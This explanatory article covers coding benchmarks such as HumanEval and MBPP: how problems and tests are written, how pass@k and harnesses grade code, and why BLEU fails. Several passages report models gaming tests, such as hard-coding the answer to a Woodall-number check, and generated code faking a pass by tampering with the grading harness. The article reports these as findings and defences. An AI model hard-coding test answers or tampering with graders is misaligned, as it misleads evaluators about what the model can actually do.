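# Coding benchmarks that specify short functions by docstring: how they are built, how pass@k scores them, and where they fail

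## What are these benchmarks, and why do they grade code by running it?

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming problems that researchers use to measure how well language models write programs. In one common kind, the model must write a single short function, usually in Python, from a brief description of what the function should do, often with an example or two. Software then runs the model's code on a handful of inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones. The problem counts as solved only if every output matches.

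Two benchmarks established the format. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, July 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 problems from OpenAI. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, August 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a set of 974 problems from Google Research.

When HumanEval appeared, most researchers graded generated code by how closely its text resembled a reference answer, not by running it. Both papers gave evidence against grading by resemblance.

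### The parts of one problem

`incr_list`, number 42 in HumanEval, takes a list of numbers and adds one to each of them. Chen and colleagues used it as the first example in their paper. In the data that OpenAI published, the problem has these parts:

| Part | What it is for `incr_list` | Does the model see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Function signature | `def incr_list(l: list):` | Yes |
| Docstring: description | Return the list with 1 added to every element | Yes |
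| Docstring: example calls | `incr_list([1, 2, 3])` gives `[2, 3, 4]`, and a second call uses a list of nine numbers | Yes |
| Reference solution | `return [(e + 1) for e in l]` | No |
| Unit tests | `[]` must give `[]`, `[3, 2, 1]` must give `[4, 3, 2]`, and a third test uses another list of nine numbers | No |

The function signature is the line that gives a function's name and inputs, here a single list named `l`. The docstring is the text at the top of a Python function explaining what the function should do. Together they make up the prompt, and the model has to continue from where the docstring ends.

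Codex, the OpenAI model that HumanEval was first used to evaluate, correctly completed the function with `return [i + 1 for i in l]`. Each program a model generates for a problem is called a sample. About 90% of the samples from the 12-billion-parameter version of Codex passed on this problem. On the paper's other two examples, 17% and 0.5% of samples passed.

The reference solution is the benchmark's own answer, labeled "canonical solution" in OpenAI's data file. It has `e` where Codex's solution has `i`, and an extra pair of brackets. Neither difference changes what the program does.

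A unit test runs a function on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. One of the Python tests for `incr_list` is `assert candidate([3, 2, 1]) == [4, 3, 2]`. Here `candidate` stands for the function the model generated, and `assert` stops the program with an error if the two sides differ. A single error fails the sample. `incr_list` has three tests, compared with an average of 7.7 for HumanEval problems, and they are not very thorough. The nine-number list in the third test differs from the one in the docstring by a single number, so the empty list is the only really new kind of input.

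MBPP problems have a plain description, usually one sentence, instead of a docstring in the strict sense. One asks for a function that checks whether a number is one less than twice its reverse (73 is, since 37 doubled is 74). Three assertions like the one above follow the description, and the same three later grade the answer, so the original MBPP has no hidden tests. A model could therefore cheat by writing code that passes only those assertions. To check for this, Austin and colleagues put one assertion in the prompt instead of three, and the model solved only three fewer problems, which suggests that models of that time made little use of the assertions.

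The usual score for both benchmarks is now pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples passes all the tests, averaged over the problems. When k is 1, this is the expected share of problems the model solves on its first attempt.

### Grading by resemblance

Researchers used to grade a model's program without tests, by measuring how similar its text was to a reference solution. Sometimes they used exact match, which accepts only identical text. More often they used BLEU, a machine translation score introduced in 2002.

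BLEU measures the share of words in a translation that also occur in a human translation of the same sentence. It does the same for runs of two, three and four words, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and lowers the score if the translation is shorter than the human one. This is a reasonable way to score sentences, because good translations of the same sentence tend to have phrases in common. It is less reliable for programs, because a programmer can rename every variable without changing what a program does, or change one character and break it.

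`incr_list` shows how badly this can go. Suppose that one model gives the answer Codex gave, and another copies the reference solution but with a minus sign where the plus should be. Split each line into its names, numbers and punctuation marks, and compare it with the reference:

| Program | Single pieces found in the reference | Runs of four found in the reference | BLEU (out of 100) | Correct? |
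|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return [i + 1 for i in l]` | 8 of 10 | 0 of 7 | 0 | Yes |
| `return [(e - 1) for e in l]` | 11 of 12 | 5 of 9 | 73 | No |

The correct program gets zero because BLEU multiplies the four shares and one of them is zero. Some versions of the formula smooth such zeros, but the wrong program still scores much higher. The wrong program fails the unit tests, though, because it returns `[2, 1, 0]` when given `[3, 2, 1]`.

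Repeated studies have found that BLEU is also unreliable across larger sets of programs. *Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?* (2019) compared BLEU with human judgments of programs that software had translated into C#. Translations that people gave full marks for meaning had BLEU scores from 0.5 to 1.0 (on a scale up to 1), and translations with a BLEU score of 0.75 had marks for meaning from 0.25 to 1. *Out of the BLEU* (2022) gives an example of a snippet that fails its task completely but scores 48 out of 100.

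Chen and colleagues ran the comparison on HumanEval by computing BLEU for all of their Codex samples, drawn at a temperature of 0.8. (Temperature controls how varied a model's samples are. At zero, the model always picks the most likely next token, the small unit of text it generates at each step.) For each problem, they plotted the scores of the correct and incorrect samples. The two distributions overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones. The evidence is strongest for the incorrect samples, because a program that fails a test must behave differently from the reference on at least one input, while a program that passes might still be wrong on inputs the tests don't cover.

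Austin and colleagues tested whether a model gets higher BLEU scores on the MBPP problems it solves more often. For each problem, they compared the average BLEU score of their largest model's samples with the share of those samples that passed. They found little correlation and cited renamed variables as one reason.

BLEU can even rank models in the wrong order. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues tested several models on problems from programming websites at three levels of difficulty. GPT-Neo, an open model, passed 14.7% of the tests on introductory problems and 6.5% on competition problems, but its BLEU score rose from 27.1 to 29.3. A version of GPT-2 with a small fraction of GPT-Neo's parameters passed fewer tests than GPT-Neo on the two harder levels but had higher BLEU scores on both. An unlucky choice of reference can't explain these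 results, because Hendrycks and colleagues compared each program with every human solution they had and kept the best score.

There is some evidence in favor of BLEU. *CodeBLEU* (2020) reports correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 between BLEU and human ratings of generated code, but code that looks right to a reader may not run correctly. *CodeBERTScore* (2023) compared BLEU with actual test results on HumanEval problems and found much weaker correlations of 0.39 for Python, 0.48 for Java and 0.11 for C++. On this measure, 1 means that two rankings agree completely and 0 means that they are unrelated. Resemblance to a reference solution is therefore somewhat related to correctness, but not closely enough to tell whether a given program works.

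Both of those papers proposed a better metric than BLEU. CodeBLEU also compares the two programs' grammatical structure and how data moves through them. CodeBERTScore compares the programs using a neural network pretrained on code, and on average it tracked test results better than the older scores. But *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (2024) found only a weak correlation between CodeBERTScore and passing the tests, and concluded that the score is not a reliable stand-in for test results.

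The same problem still occurs in neighbouring fields. *Beyond BLEU* (2026) examined low-level machine code that a model translated into ordinary source code and a compiler then translated back. Results with a BLEU score above 0.9 frequently failed to behave like the original, and results below 0.7 often succeeded.

### Grading by behaviour

The alternative is to grade functional correctness, meaning whether a program does what was asked when it runs, however it is written. Chen and colleagues give two arguments for it. First, the programs equivalent to any reference solution are too numerous and varied for a comparison with a single text to account for them all. Second, human developers already judge code this way. Some teams write tests before any code, and even where they don't, new code usually has to pass tests before it is added to a project.

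Benchmarks can only approximate functional correctness. The tests for `incr_list` cover three of the infinitely many possible lists of numbers, so a program that stored the answers for those three and returned nonsense for every other list would pass. A wrong program that passes the tests is a false positive. A false negative is a correct program that the tests reject, for example because a test requires something the docstring doesn't mention. Text comparison often makes both kinds of error. When code is graded by running it, the errors depend on the quality of the tests, which people can improve.

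Tests also take more work to set up. BLEU needs only a reference text, and the internet is full of code that can serve as one. Grading by behaviour needs programs that run on their own, test cases for every problem, and a safe place to run code that nobody has read. This largely explains why the weaker method lasted. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat et al., 2019) surveyed the datasets then available for turning natural language into code and found that most had no way to check whether a program was correct. Researchers who used those datasets had little choice but to grade code by its resemblance to a reference.

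### Where the format came from

Docstrings and tests were both in use before 2021. Researchers in program synthesis, an older field that tries to derive programs automatically from a specification, had long used pairs of inputs and outputs to define what a program should do. Kulal and colleagues applied this practice to translating natural language into code. Their dataset has 18,356 C++ programs for 677 problems from a competition website, and paid crowdworkers wrote a plain-English version of every line. A system had to turn the English back into a working program. It could try its attempts on public tests, but its final answer also had to pass hidden ones.

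Kulal and colleagues did not use BLEU even for single lines, because differently written lines such as `if (b)` and `if (b == true)` mean the same thing when `b` is a true-or-false value. Instead, they put each translated line back into the original program and ran the tests again. They also let a system make many attempts at a program, and success rose from about 25% to 44.7% with a budget of 100 attempts. They called this measure "success rate at B", where B is the budget, and Chen and colleagues credit them with the idea behind pass@k.

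According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a 2018 dataset called CONCODE already asked models to generate Java code from docstrings, but it had no tests, and its creators scored the results with BLEU. The docstrings averaged under 15 words and often left out part of what the code had to do.

APPS, built by Hendrycks and colleagues, has 10,000 problems with more than 130,000 tests, and its problem statements are long, averaging 293 words. It came out shortly before HumanEval, and models did badly on it. GPT-Neo fully solved 3.9% of the introductory problems and none of the competition ones. Austin and colleagues suspected that the wording partly explained the low scores, because competition problems often hide the task in a story. They wanted MBPP to have plain, literal descriptions, so that scores would depend more on understanding and writing code and less on working out the task.

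HumanEval combined the two lines of work by specifying each function with a docstring and grading the generated code with hidden tests. Its problems are short and self-contained, and OpenAI's staff wrote them by hand.

In the first HumanEval results, GPT-3 solved none of the problems, although its ability to write simple programs from docstrings had encouraged OpenAI's researchers to build Codex. GPT-J, an open model whose training data included some code, solved 11.4%. Codex, which OpenAI had trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub, solved 28.8% with one sample per problem.

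Austin and colleagues reported that their largest model solved 59.6% of MBPP problems, counting a problem as solved if any of 80 samples passed. Only about one in six of the individual samples was correct. Strong models now score close to the maximum on HumanEval with a single sample per problem.

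## How are the problems written and collected?

HumanEval has only 164 problems because people wrote each one from scratch. This took longer than collecting existing exercises, as Hendrycks and colleagues had done for APPS. New problems were needed because Codex had been trained on a large share of the public code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and that code already contained answers to many known exercises. Chen and colleagues point to more than ten public collections of solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site that supplied part of APPS. A model that has seen the answer to a problem may repeat it, and its score is then poor evidence of how well it writes code.

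### HumanEval

The problems cover language comprehension, reasoning, algorithms and simple mathematics. Some are about as hard as easy programming interview questions.

Writing a problem by hand makes the wording new, but not necessarily the task. Chen and colleagues admit they can't guarantee that the problems are novel, only that nobody used a program to copy them from existing sources. Many are standard exercises, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers (problem 13), finding the length of a string (problem 23) and testing whether a number is prime (problem 31). GitHub must have held thousands of solutions to each of these before 2021. Other problems are odd enough that they probably were new, such as counting how often the digit 7 appears in the integers below n that are divisible by 11 or 13 (problem 36). Problem 17 uses a notation for musical notes in which `o|` is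 a half note that lasts two beats.

Any protection this gave was temporary. OpenAI published the problems on GitHub and warns in its description of the dataset that future collections of GitHub code will probably include them.

HumanEval's prompts vary a lot in how many examples they include and how those examples are formatted. Problem 14 has one example, problem 31 has seven, and some problems have none. The examples for `incr_list` imitate a Python session, with `>>>` before each call, while other docstrings put an arrow or a double equals sign between the call and its result. Austin and colleagues noticed this irregularity when they compared HumanEval with MBPP, and remarked that docstrings in professional software are similarly irregular.

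A few prompts also contain a complete working function. Problem 10 supplies `is_palindrome`, which checks whether a string reads the same in both directions, and asks for a function that extends a string into the shortest palindrome beginning with it (`'cat'` becomes `'catac'`). Another prompt contains an encoder that splits a string into groups of three characters and rotates each group, and the model has to write the decoder. The docstring gives no examples and hardly any description, so the model has to work out how to reverse the encoder from its code. This is the problem on which only 0.5% of Codex's samples passed.

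### Counting HumanEval's tests

The average number of tests per problem depends on who is counting. Chen and colleagues give it as 7.7. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, count 9.6, with a median of 7 and a range from 1 to 105. (Their project, EvalPlus, later produced HumanEval+, a version with many more tests.)

Most of the gap comes from four problems that run their checks on random inputs. In problem 32, for example, the model has to write a function that finds a value of x at which a given polynomial equals zero. The test builds a random polynomial with two, four, six or eight coefficients, calls the model's function, and checks that the polynomial's value at the returned x is within 0.0001 of zero. It does this 100 times, with the same polynomials on every run because the random number generator always starts from the same value. In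 the copy of the data on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, the loop contains a single assertion, so the problem has one test if you count assertions as written and 100 if you count checks as they run.

Four problems have about 100 random checks each, which adds some 400 tests to the total, or about 2.4 per problem across all 164. Without them, Liu and colleagues get an average of 7.3 and a maximum of 26. Chen and colleagues do not explain how they counted to get their average of 7.7, so the difference between 7.3 and 7.7 is unexplained.

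Some problems have tests that add little to the docstring's examples, which the averages don't show. In problem 34, the model must write a function that returns the distinct elements of a list in sorted order. According to the data on Hugging Face, the only test uses a list and answer that are already in the docstring, so a program that returned that one answer for every input would pass. Problem 31, on prime numbers, has 13 tests, but seven repeat the docstring's seven examples and an eighth repeats the number 11, which leaves five numbers that aren't in the docstring. HumanEval's tests are hidden in the sense that the model never sees the test code, but it may well see some of the inputs and answers in the docstring.

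### MBPP

MBPP is almost six times as large as HumanEval, and its writers were less specialized. Austin and colleagues used a pool of crowd workers inside Google who had basic knowledge of Python. Each worker wrote a short description of a task, a function that solved it, and three assertions to check the function. The description had to be concrete enough that a person could write the code without asking questions. The function had to run by itself and print nothing. Austin and colleagues then ran every function to confirm that it passed its assertions.

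The workers were allowed to consult the internet, which makes a problem or its solution more likely to resemble something in a model's training data. Austin and colleagues raised this risk themselves.

The reference solutions average 6.8 lines, with a median of 5 and a maximum of 50. Austin and colleagues labeled a random sample of 100 problems by topic, and a problem could have several labels. Of these problems, 58% were mathematical (finding the volume of a sphere, for example), 43% involved lists, 19% involved strings, 9% involved integer sequences, and 2% involved other data structures.

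HumanEval is purely a test set, but MBPP also has problems for training. The dataset's description, Hugging Face's *Mostly Basic Python Problems*, gives the sizes of the four parts:

| Part | Problems | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 10 | Worked examples to put in front of the problem that the model has to solve |
| Test | 500 | Measuring the score |
| Fine-tuning | 374 | Further training of a model on this kind of task |
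| Validation | 90 | The remaining problems, for checks during development |

The 59.6% that Austin and colleagues reported for their largest model is therefore a share of 500 problems, not of 974.

A one-sentence description can leave out a good deal. Problem 1 supplies a grid of costs and asks for the cheapest path from the top left corner to a given position. It doesn't mention which moves are legal. The first assertion uses this grid:

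| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 |

The expected cost of reaching the bottom right corner is 8, which is correct only if diagonal steps are allowed (1 + 2 + 2 + 3). If a path can only go right and down, the lowest cost is 11 (1 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3). A programmer can learn the diagonal rule only from the assertions, so even a careful one who read just the description could easily write the wrong function.

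Austin and colleagues found similar trouble in the dataset. Some functions took a list and its length as separate inputs, which is unusual in Python. Some descriptions were ambiguous, such as one about "the number of squares in a rectangle". Some functions did things that the description didn't mention, such as rounding a number down to an integer before returning it. Austin and colleagues therefore checked part of the dataset by hand, dropping some problems and editing others until the description was clear and the tests matched it. They report 426 problems in this hand-verified set, although the version on Hugging Face has 427. In that version, problem 2 is to find the elements that two collections share, and its tests compare the results as sets, so a correct program can return the elements in any order.

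The editing raised scores substantially. Austin and colleagues gave their largest model the original and edited versions of 100 problems that were in both sets. They had changed the description or the tests in 71 of them. The model solved 63 of the originals and 79 of the edited versions. About two of the 16 extra problems were unedited, so luck accounts for a little of the gain. Most of the rest appear to be problems that the model could already have solved if the writer had explained them properly. Later audits found more faults in MBPP, including in the hand-verified set.

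### Showing the tests or hiding them

The main design difference between the two benchmarks is that MBPP shows the model its tests. This makes cheating possible, but the tests can also supply details missing from the description, as the assertions in problem 1 do.

Austin and colleagues checked for cheating by comparing prompts that contained one assertion with prompts that contained three, as part of a larger experiment. They ran their largest model, with 137 billion parameters, on the 500 test problems with zero, one, two or three assertions in the prompt. As in their main results, a problem counted as solved if at least one of 80 samples was correct. A correct sample had to pass all three assertions, including any left out of the prompt.

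| Assertions in the prompt | Problems solved | Samples that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the function's name) | 43.2% | 10.2% |
| 1 | 55.2% | 15.3% |
| 2 | 59.0% | 15.1% |
| 3 | 58.4% | 16.8% |

Adding one assertion to the prompt raised the share of problems solved by 12 percentage points, or 60 problems, probably because an assertion shows how to call the function. One MBPP problem asks for the smallest missing element in a sorted array, but its tests call `smallest_missing` with the array and two numbers. A function that accepted only the array would crash on every test, even if its method was correct.

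The second and third assertions helped much less. Austin and colleagues report a gap of only three problems between one assertion and three, but their percentages imply a gap of 16, so they may have meant three percentage points. The slight fall from two assertions to three is probably due to chance, since another run with three assertions gave 59.6%.

Even a gap of 16 problems is too small to suggest widespread cheating. A program that hard-coded only the answer shown in the prompt would fail the other two assertions, so a model that relied on hard-coding should have done far worse with one assertion than with three. The model did hard-code answers occasionally. One problem asks whether a number is a Woodall number, one in the sequence 1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383 and so on. Only one of the three assertions uses a real Woodall number, 383, and the model wrote a function that returns true for 383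 and false for everything else. The experiment used a model from 2021, though, and a more capable model might be better at exploiting tests it can see.

A model's solution can also fail on an example given in the docstring. HumanEval's problem 136 asks for the largest negative and the smallest positive integer in a list, with `None` for whichever is missing. *MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) shows a solution by Codex that crashes on the docstring's first example, a list with no negative numbers.

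Cassano and colleagues argue that hiding the tests is much better, and they removed the assertions from the prompts in their version of MBPP. But a model given only a sentence describing the problem can give its function any name, and the tests would not find it. Their software therefore reads the function's name and number of inputs from the assertions and adds a matching signature to the prompt. The signature shows how to call the function, but it can't convey a rule that only the expected answers reveal, such as the diagonal steps in problem 1.

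### Translating problems into other languages

HumanEval and MBPP test only Python. Writing equivalent sets by hand for a dozen other languages would be slow, but two groups realized that software could do most of the translation. Grading an answer requires the prompt and the tests but not the reference solution, because the model supplies the code. The software therefore never has to translate a function's body, which is the difficult part.

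Cassano and colleagues used this idea to build MultiPL-E, which translates both benchmarks into 18 languages. Each language needs its own translator, typically only about 200 lines long. At Amazon, Athiwaratkun, Gouda and colleagues built MBXP, which translates MBPP into 12 languages, and converted HumanEval in the same way (*Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models*, 2023). The X stands for the language, so the Java version is MBJP.

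The grid problem shows how the translation works. Write `grid` for the nine costs in the table above, and the first assertion in Python is:

```python
assert min_cost(grid, 2, 2) == 8
```

(Python counts from zero, so position 2, 2 is the bottom right corner.) MBXP turns this into Java in four steps:

1. **Types.** Java requires a type for every input and for the result, and MBPP doesn't give any. The software infers them from the values in the assertions. Here the grid is a list of lists of integers, and everything else is an integer. If one assertion used an integer where another used a decimal number, the software would choose a type that covers both.
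2. **Names.** Java programmers write `minCost` rather than `min_cost`, and a Java function has to belong to a class. The software creates a class named `MinCost` to hold it.
3. **Values.** Java has no direct equivalent of Python's square brackets for lists, so `[1, 2, 3]` becomes `Arrays.asList(1, 2, 3)`. The grid is a list of three such lists, so the software applies the rule to each row and then to the whole.
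4. **Comparison.** The software replaces the double equals sign with a small function named `compare`, and replaces `assert` with code that stops the program if the comparison fails.

With a shortened error message, the result is:

```java
int x0 = MinCost.minCost(grid, 2, 2);
if (!(compare(x0, 8))) {
    throw new java.lang.Exception("test case 0 did not pass");
}
```

The prompt contains a Java signature with the original description above it. Athiwaratkun and colleagues chose this order because Java programmers use it, and a model given the Python order, with the description after the signature, would not generate anything. They also turn the three assertions into examples in the description. MBXP prompts therefore still include the tests, whereas MultiPL-E prompts leave them out, so scores on the two versions of MBPP are not directly comparable.

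Athiwaratkun and colleagues also tried TransCoder, a neural network that translates code, and found it unreliable. It sometimes gave a function the wrong type of result, and it changed the name `is_undulating` to `isAbundulating`. Translating with fixed rules avoids such random mistakes, but it is harder where Python has something the other language lacks.

A common case is the tuple, a fixed sequence of values that Python treats as different from a list. JavaScript has no standard equivalent, so MultiPL-E turns both into arrays, and MBXP turns tuples into lists in every language. The translated tests therefore can't check which of the two a function returns. Cassano and colleagues found that a later version of Codex did poorly on tuple problems in many languages, but not in JavaScript.

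Missing values cause a different problem. In HumanEval's problem 12, the function must return the longest string in a list, or `None` if the list is empty. In Rust, Swift and Scala, a value that might be missing needs a wrapper, so a plain `'x'` in the Python test has to become something like `Some("x")`. The translator can add the wrapper only if the type in the signature shows that the result might be missing.

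Some problems don't translate. In Problem 22, the function must return the integers from a list that can contain anything, and one example mixes numbers, a string, an empty dictionary and an empty list. C++ and Rust normally require a more specific type, so MultiPL-E leaves out up to five such problems in some languages. It also drops three HumanEval problems whose prompts contain Python helper functions, because translating them would mean translating function bodies. In two other problems, Cassano and colleagues replaced random checks with fixed tests.

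Python's `==` operator compares two lists item by item, but in some languages the nearest equivalent checks whether they are the same object in memory. A correct answer would then fail the test, so the translators have to use a function that compares the items instead.

The description also needs some translation. MultiPL-E changes "list" to "array" or "vector" where that is the usual word. Perl has no true and false values, so a docstring that asks for `True` or `False` has to ask for 1 or an empty string. Cassano and colleagues found that translating the Python terms had a small but reliable effect on Codex's scores on the translated HumanEval problems, and that removing the docstring examples lowered them. Perl functions have no named inputs, so the translator adds lines that name them, and without those lines Codex's score fell by 8 percentage points. Changing from single-line to multi-line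 comments raised the score by 1.9 points in Racket and lowered it by 3.1 in PHP. A gap of a few points between two languages may therefore be due to the translator rather than the model.

MultiPL-E put HumanEval and MBPP into the same format, which made them easier to compare. Cassano and colleagues tested three models in 19 languages, including Python, and scores were higher on MBPP in all but six of the 57 combinations of model and language. MBPP's problems seem to be easier, since scores were higher even though its prompts in MultiPL-E had no examples to help the model.

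Translation also copies the faults of the original. Athiwaratkun and colleagues asked reviewers to check the Java and JavaScript versions of MBPP. The reviewers found almost no errors from the conversion, but they did find errors from MBPP itself. One problem is to return the most common words in a list, but a solution passes the tests only if it returns exactly four. Because the translation is automatic, someone can correct such a problem once in Python and then regenerate every other version.

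According to *A Survey of Neural Code Intelligence* (2024), the creators of the CodeGeeX model built HumanEval-X, a multilingual version of HumanEval, without rule-based automatic conversion.

### BigCodeBench

Translating the problems leaves them as simple as before. HumanEval's functions take and return plain values such as numbers, strings and lists, and most can be written with Python's basic features. Working programmers, however, spend much of their time combining functions from libraries, which are collections of code that other people have written.

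BigCodeBench also asks for a single function and checks it with unit tests, but a typical task requires calls to several different library functions. The model has to use each one correctly and pass the result of one to the next. The benchmark has 1,140 Python tasks covering 139 libraries in seven domains, according to *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2026).

To check the tasks, the benchmark's builders had other language models evaluate them and seven experts cross-check them, and people scored 97% on them on average, according to *Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025). That score suggests that nearly all the tasks were solvable as written, which needs to be established before a failure can be attributed to the model. The tasks could still have faults, and later audits looked for them.

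The rule-based translation used in MBXP and MultiPL-E would not work for many tasks that use libraries, because a rule can turn a Python list into a Java list but can't produce a Java equivalent of a Python library. The tests for these tasks also depend on the libraries, whose behaviour can change between versions.

### The choices every builder makes

OpenAI's staff wrote a small set of problems with original wording, while Google's crowd workers wrote a much larger set that needed heavy editing. Problems written either way can end up in training data once they are public. In response, some later builders commissioned new problems, as with LBPP, or continually collected recent ones from competitions, as with LiveCodeBench.

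The builder also decides how much information to put in the prompt. Each example makes the task clearer but leaves less for the hidden tests to check. With too few examples, a model can fail because the intended behavior is unclear, as the edited MBPP problems showed. No amount of information is neutral, so two benchmarks with the same problems but different prompts can give different scores.

In MBPP, the person who wrote the solution also wrote the tests, so a case that the writer overlooked is likely to be missing from both. One remedy is to generate many new inputs automatically and use the reference solution to calculate the expected answers, which is roughly how HumanEval+ was made. Athiwaratkun and colleagues considered doing this for MBXP but left it for later, because a reference solution may be only partly correct and still pass its own tests. The grid problem's reference solution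 is an example. It would crash when computing a path to the far corner of a four-by-four grid, because it sets aside space for exactly three rows and three columns, but it passes all three assertions because they use three-by-three grids.

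## How is a model's answer turned into a pass or a fail?

A harness is the software that builds the prompt, extracts the code from the model's output, runs the tests and records the result. Its settings can change a model's score by more than ten percentage points, even when the problems and tests stay the same.

### From prompt to verdict

Chen and colleagues began each HumanEval prompt with a header (such as import lines), followed by the signature and docstring. Codex then continued the text one token at a time.

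They picked each token by nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95. This method takes possible next tokens, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities add up to at least 0.95, then draws one of them at random, favoring the likelier ones. If four tokens had probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.06 and 0.04, it would keep the first three and drop the fourth. Dropping unlikely tokens matters for code because one odd token can break a program.

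Without a stopping rule, Codex would write more functions or statements after the one in the prompt, so Chen and colleagues ended generation whenever a new line began with `class`, `def`, `#`, `if` or `print`. Lines inside a Python function are indented, so these stop sequences match only text at the left margin, after the function has ended. A correct answer can still fail if the model puts a helper function below the function that calls it, because the harness cuts off the helper and the program crashes.

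The harness then joins the prompt, the model's code and the tests into one program. For `incr_list`, the result looks like this, with the docstring and the third test left out:

```python
def incr_list(l: list):
    """(docstring)"""
    return [i + 1 for i in l]

def check(candidate):
    assert candidate([]) == []
    assert candidate([3, 2, 1]) == [4, 3, 2]
    # (third test)

check(incr_list)
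```

The public harness, OpenAI's *human eval*, runs this program in a separate process and a temporary folder and discards anything it prints. Liu and colleagues report a default time limit of three seconds for all of a problem's tests together.

The harness records "passed" if the program finishes without an error and "failed" if there is any error, whether the cause is a wrong answer or a missing bracket. It records "timed out" if the program runs too long or crashes its own process before the harness has a result. OpenAI warns that correct programs may also fail if the computer runs out of memory. In OpenAI's example run, the harness grades 32,800 programs (200 for each problem) in about 16 minutes.

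### Running code that nobody has read

Codex learned from GitHub, which contains some malicious programs. A program that is simply wrong might also delete files by accident. So Chen and colleagues wanted to stop generated programs from changing the host computer or network, remaining there after the test, reading sensitive data or sending it elsewhere.

A common way to isolate a program is to run it in a container, a closed-off environment on the host computer. Ordinary containers, such as Docker's, can share some of the host's resources, which a malicious program might use to break out. Chen and colleagues chose gVisor, which emulates those resources instead of sharing them, and set firewall rules to block every network connection except those needed to control the experiment.

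The public harness has much weaker protection. It disables some risky Python functions, including ones that delete files or start other programs, but OpenAI warns in the code that this is not a security sandbox. OpenAI also disabled the line that runs the generated program so that users would read the warning before enabling it.

A generated program could also interfere with its own grading. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) describes a harness with two checks against this. Before the generated code runs, the harness saves its own copy of the function that writes the result, and after the tests finish, it requires an explicit success signal. These checks make a program less likely to fake a pass by tampering with Python's output functions, although a determined attacker could still get around them.

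### One failed test fails the program

A sample has to pass every test, so OpenAI's harness stops at the first failed assertion. EvalPlus does the same unless the user asks for details of every test.

For APPS, Hendrycks and colleagues also reported the share of tests passed, which gives partial credit. Chen and colleagues decided against this score and kept to the share of problems solved. They noted that partial credit served only to make the measurements less noisy, because models had fully solved so few APPS problems.

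Partial credit can be misleading. GPT-Neo, for example, got some credit on the competition problems without solving any of them. In MBPP, a function that returned `False` for every input would pass two of the three tests for Woodall numbers, even though it is wrong for every Woodall number.

Requiring a program to pass every test has disadvantages too. A program that fails only on empty lists gets the same score as one that never works, and one faulty test can make a problem unsolvable. A program that is too slow also fails, even if its answers are right. On APPS, Chen and colleagues separately counted programs that gave no wrong answers but exceeded a three-second limit on at least one test. With 1,000 samples per problem, Codex solved 3.7% of the interview-level problems, or 7.9% if these slow programs count as correct.

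### What chat models changed

Codex continued the prompt, so its output was already code. A chat model replies to the prompt instead. It may start with a sentence of explanation, give the whole function in a Markdown code block (marked off by rows of backticks), and finish with some notes. The text around the function isn't Python, and a single line of it can make the program fail. The original stop sequences would also end generation just before the answer, because the function in the reply starts with `def` on a new line.

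Harnesses for chat models add an instruction to the prompt and extract the code from the reply. Liu and colleagues wrapped the signature and docstring in a simple instruction and took whatever was inside the code block. They initially allowed each model 512 tokens, but ChatGPT needed more on about 11% of problems because it tended to repeat the problem and explain its answer at length. They raised its limit to 1,024 tokens for problems with very long descriptions, which kept the harness from cutting off some answers before the code was complete.

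A model's score can drop when the scoring script fails to extract its code. *Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking* (2025) tested Dream 7B, which generates text by filling in masked positions instead of always writing from left to right. Its HumanEval score was around 8% below the published one because the model sometimes put its code in code blocks, which the scoring script couldn't run. Extracting the code from the blocks reduced the gap to under 2%.

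The *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024), on models from the Korean company Naver, found that base models (those not trained to follow instructions) often left out the spaces at the start of their answer. Python uses those spaces to tell which lines belong to a function, so without them a correct line such as `return [i + 1 for i in l]` produces an error. The evaluators added the missing spaces for every base model.

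Evaluators disagree about whether to add missing imports. A function that calls `math.sqrt` crashes unless `import math` comes first. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023) removed code block markers, extracted the function and cut any sentences after it, but did not add missing imports. *DOMAINEVAL* (2024), a benchmark covering several fields of programming, added them on the grounds that the omission was tolerable and could distort the results. Both choices are defensible. Code without the import doesn't run, but forgetting one line is a much smaller mistake than choosing the wrong method.

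The same extraction rule can also work for one model and fail on another. *CodeTransBenchmark* (2026) compared extraction methods on a related task, translating programs between languages. One simple method lowered a model's accuracy by only 0.75 percentage points compared with a better method, but it failed to extract code properly from the output of four models that had no special training in coding. A more flexible method, which scores pieces of text to separate code from prose and repairs missing code block markers, worked best for every model. A benchmark with a poor extractor can therefore rank models partly by how they format their replies.

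### Three harnesses compared

EvalPlus, which runs HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and EvalScope, an open-source evaluation toolkit, both differ from OpenAI's harness in ways that can affect the score:

| | OpenAI's human-eval | EvalPlus | EvalScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting the code | Left to the user, who must supply only the text that follows the prompt | Accepts a completion or a whole program, and has a separate tool for cleaning up output | Takes code from Markdown blocks if there are any |
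| Default time limit | 3 seconds for all of a problem's tests | Four times the reference solution's running time, but at least 1 second | 4 seconds per problem |
| Isolation | Running code is switched off until the user enables it; OpenAI advises a sandbox | Docker strongly recommended | Runs code on the user's computer by default; sandbox strongly recommended |

Liu and colleagues changed the time limit because three seconds for a whole set of tests made little sense once HumanEval+ had hundreds of tests per problem, and because some problems take longer than others. Their first version gave each test four times the reference solution's time, with a minimum of 0.2 seconds. EvalPlus later raised the default minimum to one second. It still warns that a slow or overloaded computer can make results vary, such as a machine with four processor cores running 64 tests at once.

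Liu and colleagues also required most outputs to match exactly, but allowed decimal numbers to differ by the margin HumanEval gives for the problem, or by one millionth if it gives none. Without this margin, harmless rounding could make a correct program fail.

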